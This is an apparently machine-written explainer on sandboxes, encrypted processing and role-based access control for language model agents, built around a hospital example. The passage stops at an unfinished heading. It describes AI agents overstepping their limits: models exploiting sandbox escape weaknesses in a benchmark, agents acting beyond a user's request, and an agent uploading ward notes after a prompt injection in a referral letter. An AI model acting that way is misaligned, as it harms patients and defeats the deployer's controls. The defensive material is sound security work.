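# Sandboxing, Encrypted Data Processing and Role-Based Access Control for Language Model Systems

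## The parties, the data and the three layers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Most organisations that use one connect it to documents, user accounts and other programs. A *language model system* is the model together with its serving software, document store, tools and accounts. A system that calls tools or runs code over several steps is an *agent*.

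Three layers of technical protection can limit such a system. A *sandbox* limits which files, network addresses and system resources a program can reach. Encrypted processing determines who can see the data while a computer works on it. Either the hardware shields a region of memory from the machine's owner, or cryptography lets the machine compute on data that it never holds in readable form. *Role-based access control* determines what a given user may obtain by attaching permissions to roles, such as nurse or clerk, and giving each user the permissions of the roles they hold.

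A hospital might give its clerks, nurses and doctors an AI assistant that searches patient notes and runs small programs, for instance to plot a patient's blood values. The assistant's model runs on graphics processors (GPUs) that the hospital rents from a cloud company. Each of the three layers is useful here, but one kind of mistake gets past all of them.

### How a question becomes an answer

Training produces a large set of fixed numbers, the model's *weights*. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. When a doctor asks which antibiotics a patient has had, a search program first looks through the *document store*, the hospital's collection of notes, and copies the best matches next to the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The question, the retrieved notes and the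 hospital's standing instructions together form the *prompt*. The *context* is everything the model can draw on at a given moment, meaning the prompt plus anything the model and its tools have added since.

The computation has two phases. In *prefill* the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In *decode* it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the serving software keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in every layer of the network. At each step the model compares the current token with the stored keys and blends the stored values in proportion to the match. This stored attention state is the *key-value cache*, or KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

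2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel strands of the attention mechanism) in each layer, D the length of each list, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 stands for key and value. In a typical model with 70 billion weights, which has 80 layers, 8 such heads and lists of 128 two-byte numbers, a single token takes up 320 KiB. A patient file of 32,000 tokens then needs about 10 GiB, and a hundred doctors with such files open at once need close to 1 TiB, far more than one GPU holds.

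Serving software therefore often moves the cache to ordinary memory or to other machines. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, point out that operators almost always store and transmit the cache unencrypted, and they rebuilt users' prompts from it. In one of their attacks, the attacker runs a copy of the same model, tries candidate tokens for one position at a time, and keeps the token whose cache entry is closest to the stolen one. Anyone who holds both the cache and the weights should count as able to read the notes.

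Most of the text that passes through these systems is input. The trace in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) covers 6.1 billion requests to one company's platform between April 2025 and April 2026, with 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens. The average request had roughly 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens. A protection that inspects only output would cover less than a tenth of the text.

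A model only produces tokens. To plot blood values, it writes a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a program and its inputs. Other software reads the call, runs the program and puts the result back into the context. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) calls this surrounding software the *harness*. The harness also limits how many steps an agent may take and can hold an action until a person approves it. Files and network connections change only when the harness acts on the model's text, so it is a natural place to enforce limits.

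### Who needs protection from whom

The *users* are the clerks, nurses and doctors. The *deployer* is the hospital, which offers them the system. A *model provider* trained the model, and a *cloud operator* runs the physical machines and the software that manages them. One company may be both. An *outside attacker* has no account.

The hospital wants to hide its notes from the provider and the operator, while the provider may want to hide its weights from the hospital. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for protecting the hospital's data, under which only the client can read the prompt and the answer, from end to end. But the standard treats the client as one party, so it does not distinguish between a clerk and a psychiatrist at the same hospital.

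Users who share a server can also threaten one another. Many prompts begin with the same text, e.g. the hospital's standing instructions, and serving software saves prefill work by reusing the cache from an earlier request with the same beginning, which makes the first token arrive sooner. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how an attacker can send a guess, time the reply, and infer from a fast one that somebody else's prompt began the same way. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works in practice, because serving programs compare prompts in blocks and the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. The default block in the widely used vLLM is 16 tokens, according to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026). But their calculation assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the text, and on a standard admission form the attacker may know everything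 but the name.

The model also belongs on this list of parties. It makes mistakes, and it is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which it treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. Someone who cannot log in to the hospital's system can still send the hospital a referral letter containing a sentence that tells the reader to upload all files in the folder to some address. The search program retrieves the letter, the harness copies it into the prompt, and the model receives the letter and the doctor's request as a single sequence of tokens. Markers can label the letter as data, but nothing in the computation enforces the label, so whether the model treats the letter as data depends on its training.

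*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes injection from its effects on the machine. An injection changes the model's decisions, while the execution layer determines what those decisions can do. Even a model that has not been hijacked can do damage if the system allows any action, but an action the system refuses has no effect, even if an injection prompted it. Designers should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component, however good it is.

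### Least privilege, enforcement points and the trusted computing base

Much of the vocabulary for these conflicts goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out design principles for computers with many users. Under one of these, *least privilege*, every program and every user should have only the rights needed for the job. For example, a clerk who books appointments needs names and dates of birth but not diagnoses, and a program that plots blood values needs those values but not a network connection.

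Rights have no effect unless some part of the system checks them. An *enforcement point* is where the system checks a request against a policy and allows or refuses it. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes it from the *decision point*, which evaluates the policy and computes the answer for the enforcement point to carry out. At the hospital, the decision point might be a service that holds the staff roster, and the enforcement point a filter in front of the document store. A line in the prompt that forbids the model to discuss diagnoses with clerks is neither, since the model may fail to follow it. Zhou and colleagues instead describe declarative rules that the harness enforces at run time, including organisation-wide rules that individual projects cannot override.

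Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, and they were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, if a search index copied each note's permissions a month ago, a nurse who has since changed wards may still find her former patients' notes in it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets similar requirements for programs. It treats applications as subjects, just like people, and requires authentication and authorisation for each request, even from inside the internal network. An agent on the hospital's own server would therefore need the same checks as any other subject.

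The *trusted computing base* of a protection is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry expressly includes firmware, the software built into devices. Calling a part "trusted" means only that a fault in it would break the protection, not that it deserves trust. For the filter in front of the document store, the base includes the filter, the staff directory, the operating system and the cloud operator's management software. Hardware-protected memory removes the operator's software from the base and adds the processor's maker. With fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data, secrecy depends on the hospital's own computers and on the cryptography, though the operator could still return a wrong result.

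### Four failures at the hospital

Suppose a clerk asks for a diagnosis recorded in a note that clerks may not read. Role-based access control filters the note out of the search results, so the diagnosis never enters the context and no wording of the request can extract it from there. The clerk may still infer something from the remaining results, such as an appointment with an oncologist. Without this filter, a sandbox would not prevent the disclosure, because the answer travels through the ordinary channel and no program exceeds its limits. Encryption would protect the diagnosis from others but still deliver it to the clerk.

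A doctor asks an agent to summarize the night's letters, and one letter contains an injected instruction to upload files. The role check passes because the agent works for the doctor, who may read those files. Encrypted processing may hide the files from the cloud operator, but it does not stop the upload. A sandbox stops it if its rules permit traffic only to the hospital's own servers. The model still writes the command and the program starts, but the connection fails. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *confinement*, which lets a borrowed program use data but not release it.

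**A cloud administrator reads the machine's memory.** The memory holds prompts, KV cache and weights. Role checks and ordinary sandbox rules cannot prevent this because they are programs running on a machine that the administrator controls at a lower level. The encrypted processing layer addresses this case. One form is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose memory the operator's software cannot read or alter. Before sending any notes, the hospital can check the set-up through attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine has loaded.

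**A doctor's agent writes to the wrong person.** Dr Weber asks her agent to send a discharge note to Dr Martin, the patient's family doctor. Her address book has two Dr Martins, and the agent picks the wrong one. Her permissions let her read the note and write to both doctors. The sandbox permits traffic to the mail server, and encryption protects the note in transit. None of the three layers catches the mistake, because they check what Dr Weber and her programs may do, not which doctor she meant. The harness can ask her to confirm the recipient, but this only helps if she reads the question.

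Rashidi cites a measurement of a related failure, in which coding agents took benign actions beyond the user's request at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers among the 39 works in the review addresses this problem. The 17.1% figure is a maximum and comes from coding, so it can't be used as an error rate for hospital mail, but it suggests that such mistakes are too common for a deployer to ignore.

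### How to measure what protection costs

Overhead compares a protected run with the same run without the protection:

overhead = (protected − unprotected) / unprotected × 100%

The quantity can be time, memory or money. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) defines *time to first token* as the delay between the request and the first token of the answer, and *time per output token* as the average gap between tokens after that. Prefill accounts for most of the time to first token when prompts are long, and decode determines the time per output token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual targets for chat as 0.5 to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one.

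An answer of N tokens takes the time to first token plus (N − 1) times the time per output token. If the first token takes one second and each later token takes 50 milliseconds, a 400-token answer takes about 21 seconds. A protection that adds half a second only at the start increases the time to first token by 50% and the total time by 2.4%. One that slows every decode step by a tenth does not change the time to first token but increases the total time by 9.5%. An overhead percentage therefore means little without the measure it refers to and the lengths of the prompt and answer.

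An obvious defence against the timing attack between users is to give each user a separate cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* reports that in its experiments this raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on the larger Llama-2-70B, both models from 2023. The slowdown also depends on how much the prompts of different users overlap, and users with no text in common would see none.

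*Throughput* is the number of tokens per second that a server produces under a given load. A slowdown gives different percentages when measured as lost throughput and as added time. A run that takes twice as long has a time overhead of 100% but a throughput loss of 50%. A protection that occupies GPU memory can also lower throughput, because a server works on many requests at once and each needs room for its KV cache, so fewer requests fit.

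Start-up time matters whenever the system has to create something new for a request. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) puts the cold start of a model server, which has to load gigabytes of weights, at tens of seconds to minutes. A sandbox for one short program has to start much faster, or the doctor will wait longer for the sandbox than for the plot.

If the hospital rents GPUs by the hour, processing 20% fewer tokens per hour raises the cost of each token by 25%. Cache reuse can change the bill much more, because a prompt that hits the cache skips prefill. *Tutti* (2026) reports that this saves up to about 90% per token. A rule against cache reuse between users may therefore add more to the bill than you would expect from the extra waiting time.

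## How sandboxes isolate a program, and what each kind costs

A program can compute in its own memory, but for anything else, such as using the disk or the network, it must make a *system call*, a request to the *kernel*, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. To read a file on Linux, a program passes the file's path to the `openat` system call. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the program's user account may read the file, and returns a *file descriptor*, a number that the program uses for all later reads. If an agent starts a plotting program under Dr Weber's account, that program can open every file that Dr Weber can.

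A sandbox narrows this access. Sandboxes differ in which component controls whether a request reaches the real machine, and therefore in their trusted computing base. Suppose the plotting program needs only `/work/blood.csv`, but a bug or an injected instruction makes it request `/srv/notes/ward3.txt`, which holds a whole ward's notes. Each of the five common designs stops this request at a different point.

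### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest design runs the program as a normal process on the *host*, the real machine, and gives the host's kernel extra rules for it. On Linux, one such mechanism is *seccomp*, which makes the kernel run a small filter at every system call. The filter can read which call the program is making and the raw numbers it passes, so it can block whole kinds of calls, such as those that load code into the kernel. It cannot single out one file, because the program passes the path as a memory address and the filter cannot read the text stored there.

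*Landlock*, another Linux mechanism, does work on paths. Before the untrusted code starts, its process gives the kernel a list of the directories the code will need, and the kernel then denies that process and its children access to everything else. If the list contains only `/work` and the system's program libraries, the request for the ward notes fails with a "permission denied" error. On macOS, *Seatbelt* works similarly, with the kernel checking what a process tries to do against a profile of permitted operations.

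*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is a sandbox for agents that uses the Linux mechanisms Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules the deployer can fix in advance. For decisions that depend on run-time values, seccomp forwards selected calls to a *supervisor*, a process outside the sandbox. Forwarding can create a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* race. If the supervisor reads an argument, approves it and lets the call continue, the kernel reads the argument again from the program's memory, where another thread may have replaced it. Sandlock avoids this race by leaving path rules to Landlock. For network connections that need a check, the supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any call that neither the fixed rules nor the supervisor can check safely.

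The trusted computing base here is the host's whole kernel plus the supervisor. A single exploitable kernel flaw can expose everything on the machine, unless the seccomp filter blocks the calls that lead to it. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the attacks they defend against and recommend a microVM when mutually hostile customers share a machine.

### Containers, and whether they count as sandboxes

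A *container* is a group of processes with its own view of the machine. Linux *namespaces* give it separate lists of file systems, process numbers and network interfaces, and *cgroups* cap the memory and processor time it can use. Software such as Docker sets up the container from an *image*, a packaged file tree with the programs a task needs. When the plotting program tries to open the ward notes, the kernel looks up the path in the container's own file tree and finds no such file. But if somebody has made the hospital's notes directory visible inside the container for convenience, the lookup succeeds.

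The host's kernel still does the lookup, so a kernel bug affects every container (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). An attacker who exploits such a bug can reach the host and every other container on it.

A container limits what a program can reach, so it is a sandbox by the definition used here. One objection is that developers adopted containers mainly to package and deploy software, and that the boundary consists of many separate settings, any of which can be wrong. CVE-2024-21626 supports this objection. It is a flaw in runc, the program that Docker and many other tools use to create containers. Rashidi describes how runc leaked a file descriptor that pointed to a directory on the host, which let a specially prepared container escape into the host's file system. The attack needed no kernel flaw, because namespaces control which names a process can look up, and a descriptor that is already open bypasses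 the lookup. The developers have patched runc, but the flaw shows that a container's trusted computing base includes the program that creates it.

Agents may also look for such openings themselves. Rashidi's review covers SandboxEscapeBench, a test that plants known weaknesses in containers, from wrong settings to kernel flaws. In that test, capable models could find and exploit these weaknesses.

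The argument for using containers depends on hardening them. A hardened container runs its programs without administrator rights, or maps the container's administrator to an unprivileged account on the host. Its image is read-only, it can access only the host directories the task needs, and a seccomp filter blocks the system calls its programs don't use. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) addresses this filtering, and *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) extends it to the parameters of the calls. A filter would have done little against the runc flaw, because nearly every program has to open files. An unprivileged host account would have limited the escaped program to what that account could read and write.

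Whether a hardened container is enough depends on what lies outside it. It's a reasonable choice if the hospital runs its doctors' plotting programs on a separate machine that holds no other data, because an attacker who escapes gains little, but it's a poor choice if several hospitals share the machine.

### A second kernel in front of the first

*gVisor*, an open-source system from Google, puts another kernel, the *Sentry*, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process. gVisor intercepts the program's system calls, and the Sentry handles most of them itself. A helper process, the *Gofer*, passes file requests on to the host. When the plotting program tries to open the ward notes, the Sentry looks up the path in the file tree it keeps for that sandbox and finds nothing, so the host's kernel never receives the program's `openat` call.

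An attacker who knows of a flaw in the host's kernel therefore cannot make the faulty call directly. The attacker has to get gVisor's own processes to trigger the flaw, or take over the Sentry and then attack the host through the system calls the Sentry can still make. The trusted computing base contains the Sentry, the Gofer and the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* rates this isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's, because the host still handles some system calls.

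A second kernel also has to imitate the first one well. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* objects that gVisor omits some system calls and so supports fewer programs than Docker does. This objection is now somewhat weaker for agents. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on the project's own site, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three different agents in gVisor on one cloud machine, together with a GPU model server, the Chrome browser, a chat server and Docker itself. They hit one incompatibility. Containers could not find each other by name under one of Docker's tools, so Perot and Chen assigned fixed addresses. One agent's image runs as root, the administrator account, which they consider safe because root inside a gVisor sandbox does not have administrator powers on the host. Perot and Chen have an interest in the project, but their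 demonstration covers the kinds of software that agents use.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, the *guest* kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. The processor keeps the guest apart from the host. When the guest needs a device, control passes to the host's kernel and to a *virtual machine monitor*, the program that simulates disks and network cards. A *microVM* has only the few simulated devices a server program needs. Amazon's *Firecracker* is a monitor that runs microVMs. *Kata Containers* starts each container inside its own lightweight virtual machine, so deployers can keep using their container tools.

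In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the whole request for the ward notes. It searches the file system on its virtual disk and doesn't find them. If the file were there, the host would receive only requests for numbered disk blocks, with no file path. The host therefore can't enforce a rule such as "blood values but not notes" on individual files. The deployer enforces it by choosing which files to put on the virtual disk.

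A flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of that one guest. To get further, the attacker needs another flaw in the monitor, the virtualisation part of the host's kernel or the processor, which together form the core of the trusted computing base. The runc leak would not have helped the program, because its system calls go to the guest kernel, which has no access to the host's open files. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker for agents for this reason, calling it the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. Protecting the guest from the host as well requires a confidential virtual machine, which belongs to the second layer.

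### WebAssembly

*WebAssembly* is an instruction format for programs that a host program, called a *runtime*, translates and executes. It has no instruction for making a system call. The runtime confines a WebAssembly program to its own block of memory and supplies the only functions through which it can reach anything outside. The usual interface for files gives the program handles to certain directories when it starts, and the program opens files relative to a handle. If the plotting program holds only a handle for `/work`, it has no way to refer to the ward notes.

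The trusted computing base consists of the runtime, including its compiler, and the host's kernel. A kernel flaw matters only if the program can trigger it through one of the supplied functions. A compiler error that omits a memory check is more dangerous because it can expose the runtime's process and its permissions on the host.

The practical limit of WebAssembly sandboxes is compatibility. Developers have to compile a program and all its libraries for WebAssembly, but an agent that writes shell commands and installs packages relies on a complete Linux system. These sandboxes therefore suit plug-ins and small calculations better than general coding work.

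### Start-up time and memory

Wang and Zheng timed a minimal job, a command that prints a word, on a six-core workstation with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, about a quarter of a second. These are medians of 20 runs after a warm-up, so they exclude the time to download an image. Wang and Zheng made Sandlock, but they used the standard Docker set-up, which they consider the more favourable one for Docker. They also list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but they timed neither, so those figures give only the order of magnitude.

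Firecracker is usually said to start in about 125 milliseconds and use under 5 MiB of memory. Both figures come from its makers, in the project's specification and in a 2020 conference paper by Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon. The specification defines the start time as the time from the command that starts the machine to the first ordinary process in the guest, with a minimal kernel and file system and the text console switched off. The 5 MiB is the memory used by the monitor alone, when it runs a guest with one virtual processor and 128 MiB of its own memory. A guest that has to load Python and a plotting library takes longer to be ready for use and needs far more memory. *Tracekit Box* gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

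*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports memory measured in use for LLM-in-Sandbox, a system that gives a model a Docker container with a terminal, a file editor and some scientific Python libraries. Each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Running 512 of them on one server took about 100 GB, or 5% of the machine's 2 TB. These figures include the programs inside the container, so they can't be compared with Firecracker's 5 MiB.

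The number of containers a deployer needs depends on the work. According to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), agents that search the web or answer questions from documents can send the tool calls of many simultaneous requests to one shared container. Coding agents commonly get a separate container for each request, because their programs would interfere with one another in a shared one and each request has its own files that must be kept. A hundred open plotting containers, one per doctor, need at most about 20 GB in total, by Cheng and colleagues' figures. The key-value cache for a hundred long patient files needs about fifty times as much.

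Disk space can be the larger requirement. Cheng and colleagues use one 1.1 GB image for all tasks and let the model install whatever else it needs. They cite 6 TB for a collection of software-engineering tasks that each have their own image. Installing packages during the task saves that space, but the sandbox's policy then has to allow some network traffic.

Getting an agent ready to work often takes much longer than creating its sandbox. In the coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, which lasted 5 to 11 minutes, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time. That is more than a minute, whereas an empty Docker container starts in a quarter of a second. A deployer who wants to shorten the wait should look at what happens during start-up before switching to a faster kind of sandbox.

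### System calls and calculation

How much a sandbox slows a running program depends mainly on how often the program reaches outside its own memory. In every design except WebAssembly, the processor executes ordinary calculations directly, so a program that fits a curve to blood values for ten seconds runs at close to full speed. WebAssembly has to translate the code and guard its memory accesses, which can also slow the calculation. For system calls, the extra time is roughly the number of intercepted calls multiplied by the time each interception takes.

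Wang and Zheng measured both ends of this range. Under Sandlock's default rules, where the kernel handles almost everything itself, the in-memory database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second, against 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the noise. When the supervisor has to check every network message, a short exchange takes 55 microseconds instead of 20, which adds 35 seconds over a million exchanges. This delay would be negligible for an agent that calls a language model over the network, because it waits between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds for each reply.

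In the same tests, Redis in Docker reached only about 76% of its unprotected throughput, which is surprising because Docker adds no second kernel. In the short-exchange test, with both programs inside the sandbox, Docker was as fast as the bare machine. The slowdown therefore probably comes from the route that network traffic takes into the container, and it doesn't show that containers are slow in general.

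*Caging the Agents* (2026) gives approximate figures for gVisor's overhead in a healthcare deployment. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files from start to end was about 20% to 40% slower. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from a model in the cloud, and file reading did not hold up those calls, so the overhead hardly affected response times. An agent that reads thousands of large scan images would slow down noticeably. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* reports that Kata performs worse than a Docker container.

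### Undoing what a program did

A sandbox limits the damage a program can do, but it can't undo that damage. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in its own workspace, it breaks no sandbox rule, but the work is still lost. Some sandboxes therefore save *checkpoints* so that the agent can return to an earlier state. Agents that try several solutions and go back when one fails need checkpoints constantly.

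The state is difficult to restore because its two parts, the files on disk and the memory of the running programs, have to match. If the sandbox restores only the files, a running program's memory may still hold file contents that are no longer on disk. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) observed in *DeltaBox* that little changes between a coding agent's steps. On average, a step altered 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the layer that the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the process and starts a new process from that copy, duplicating a memory page only when a process writes to it.

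The team replayed recorded searches by a coding agent on real software bugs and measured these averages on a 96-core server:

| System | What it restores | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | processes and files inside a running microVM | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| File copy and replay | copied files, then every earlier command again | 313 ms, once per task | 14,221 ms |

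In the published measurements, only DeltaBox's rollback takes single-digit milliseconds, although Rashidi's review gives that figure for both rollback and checkpoint. A rollback takes 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox has discarded the frozen process to save memory. The agent doesn't have to wait for the checkpoint, because DeltaBox makes it while the model is working out the next step.

A search in these tests made on average 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 rollbacks. Based on the table, that means about 40 seconds of waiting with E2B and 0.05 seconds with DeltaBox. In full replays, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time on E2B and 46.3% on CubeSandbox, while DeltaBox added 1% to 2%. DeltaBox is faster partly because it isolates branches less strongly. All the branches of one search share a microVM and its kernel, while the slower systems give each branch its own machine. This is usually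 acceptable because the branches belong to the same task and user.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) takes a simpler approach and treats each command as a transaction. The system runs known harmless commands immediately and blocks known destructive ones. Before any other command, it copies the workspace, and it restores the copy if the command fails. In 20 attempts of each kind, the system blocked every listed destructive command and reversed every failure. However, it blocks commands based on their text, so the blocking is not a boundary in the sense used here. Wang and Zheng point out that hostile code can rename a tool or rebuild it under another name.

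Installing a Python package took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with this system's workspace copy. Yan reports the difference of 1.82 seconds as an overhead of 14.5%, but it is 39% of the direct time. Most of the extra time went into copying the 250 MB workspace. If copying time grows in proportion to size, a 10 GB workspace would add more than a minute to every such command.

Neither system can take back data that has already left the machine. Yan notes that restoring files does not undo a web request. Dr Weber's discharge note, for example, would stay in the wrong Dr Martin's inbox.

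### Separating an agent's tools from one another

All of these boundaries separate a program from the machine. But when several of an agent's tools share one context, text from one tool can change how the model uses another, and no kernel can detect this interference.

*IsolateGPT* (2024) gives each app its own space, called a *spoke*, with its own use of the model. A central *hub* passes requests between spokes and prompts the user for permission before data moves from one app to another. In one test case, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight through a travel app. Without isolation, the model passed the medical history to the airline booking. Under IsolateGPT, the hub prompted the user, who refused, and the travel app had to request the missing details.

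The researchers also ran 1,598 prepared attacks, using GPT-4 as the model. Of these, 20.2% succeeded against a version without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. Their success depends on whether the user reads the warning, so the remaining risk is between zero and 7.6%. Newer models may recognise more or fewer of the attacks.

The overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries. Unlike gVisor's or Docker's overhead, it comes mainly from inference, because the hub has to plan which app to use and every app that takes part needs the model to read and phrase requests. A faster kernel or a lighter sandbox would do little to reduce it.

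### From a slower tool to a slower task

A sandbox of the ordinary kind slows down only the part of a task in which programs run. While the model is generating text, the sandbox sits idle. If the start-up time stays the same, the effect on the whole task is

task overhead = share of time spent in tools × slowdown of the tools

Cheng and colleagues measured the share of total time spent running programs for four models on tasks in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following. The share was 1.9% to 2.3% with three of the models and 3.5% with the fourth. If programs run for 2 seconds of a 100-second task, a sandbox that makes them take 30% longer adds 0.6 seconds, or 0.6%, to the task.

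Coding is different, because an agent that repairs software installs packages, compiles code and runs tests. *AgentCgroup* measured 144 such tasks. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 19.8% of the time with the model Haiku and 34.9% with the model GLM. The same 30% slowdown would lengthen these average tasks by 5.9% and 10.5%. The share ranged from 0% to 86% across individual tasks, and at 86% the slowdown would lengthen a 100-second task to almost 126 seconds. The slowdown itself may also be larger for coding, because compilers and package installers open many files, which is the operation an extra kernel slows most.

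A harness that creates a new sandbox for every command also adds start-up time to each one. Wang and Zheng describe agents that run dozens of commands a minute. Over sixty commands, start-up adds 15 seconds to the task with Docker, at a quarter of a second each, and 0.3 seconds with Sandlock. Keeping one container for the whole task avoids nearly all of this delay, but later commands can then access whatever earlier ones left behind.

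For the hospital's plotting programs, speed is therefore a weak reason to settle for a plain container, because even a 30% slowdown in gVisor or a microVM would be negligible compared with the time the model takes to answer. A software team whose agents compile all day does have to trade speed against isolation, and it should measure what share of its agents' time goes to running tools before choosing a sandbox.

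## What a sandbox policy lets through

Suppose the hospital runs Dr Weber's plotting program in a microVM that has a whole ward's notes on its virtual disk and an open internet connection. The agent follows an injected instruction to upload the notes, and the upload succeeds. The program does not need to escape the microVM, because the guest kernel is opening a file on its own disk and the host is forwarding ordinary network traffic.

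A deployer therefore has to judge the policy and the boundary separately. The *policy* is the set of rules for which files a program may read and write, which addresses it may contact, and which keys and passwords it may use. The *boundary* is the mechanism, such as a second kernel, that stops the program from getting around those rules. Even a strong boundary doesn't prevent harm that a careless policy allows.

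### File rules

A file rule can let a program read a path, write to it, or do neither. For confidential data, read access matters at least as much as write access, though people tend to worry more about writing because it can destroy work. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a sandbox for the shell commands it runs. By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, but they can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic warns that this includes files with *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to other services. The user can block a directory but allow part of it, because the rule with the narrower path applies. The hospital, for example, could block `/srv` and allow `/srv/plots`.

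Write access needs exceptions even inside the project. A sandboxed program can act outside the sandbox without breaking out if it can change a file that another program will run later. For example, a command could add a line to the file that the computer runs whenever Dr Weber opens a terminal. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to shell startup files in the project directory, to Claude Code's own settings and to the scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also keeps the `.git` folder and its own settings folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

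Anthropic also notes that a read-only copy of a project can still expose credentials that developers left in it, and it suggests copying only the files the agent needs. It describes an *overlay* for changes that need review, which collects the agent's writes in a separate layer that a person can inspect and then apply or discard.

### Network rules

The strictest rule for egress, the traffic leaving a sandbox, is to allow none. The plotting program can work under this rule. Agents that need a few services usually get an *allowlist* of permitted destinations, and the sandbox blocks all others.

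To enforce the list, the sandbox has to block every connection that would bypass it. On Linux, Claude Code starts each command in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside. Commands can connect only through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside. The proxy checks the requested hostname against the list. Claude Code's list starts empty, and when a command requests a new host, the user decides whether to allow it, or in one mode a second model does.

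Because web traffic is encrypted, the proxy normally reads only the hostname. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox may be able to declare a permitted name and reach a different host. A stricter proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on. This proxy handles all the agent's web traffic in readable form, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base for that data.

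A permitted host name may lead to a machine on the hospital's internal network. Codex's proxy blocks names that lead to private addresses unless the user makes an exception. Claude Code's proxy blocks names that lead back to the user's own computer, but it connects to permitted names on a private network. A hospital's records server is usually on such a network, so the hospital should choose the names on its list with care. Codex's proxy is off by default, and if a user turns on network access without it, commands can contact any address.

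A sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access can send out any keys it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access can change the system to gain network access.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent that fetches lab results needs a key for the lab's server. If the key is in a file inside the sandbox, an injected instruction can make the agent send the key to someone else, who can then use it until the hospital cancels it. Anthropic recommends keeping the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy checks the request, adds the key and forwards it. The proxy can also log each use of the key.

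Some programs won't run unless they find a key. Claude Code can give these programs a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. The proxy has to decrypt the requests to do this. For each key, the user can list the hosts that may receive it. Without such a list, the proxy inserts the key into requests to every permitted host, so if a program sends the placeholder to a permitted software download site, that site receives the real key.

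The web version of Claude Code has a more specific proxy for Git. Git in the sandbox holds only a limited credential for the proxy. Before adding the real token, the proxy checks the operation itself, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch the user configured.

Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. If the lab key also permits deleting results, the agent can delete them through the proxy. To prevent this, the hospital has to restrict the key's rights or have the proxy refuse deletions.

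### The modes of Claude Code and Codex

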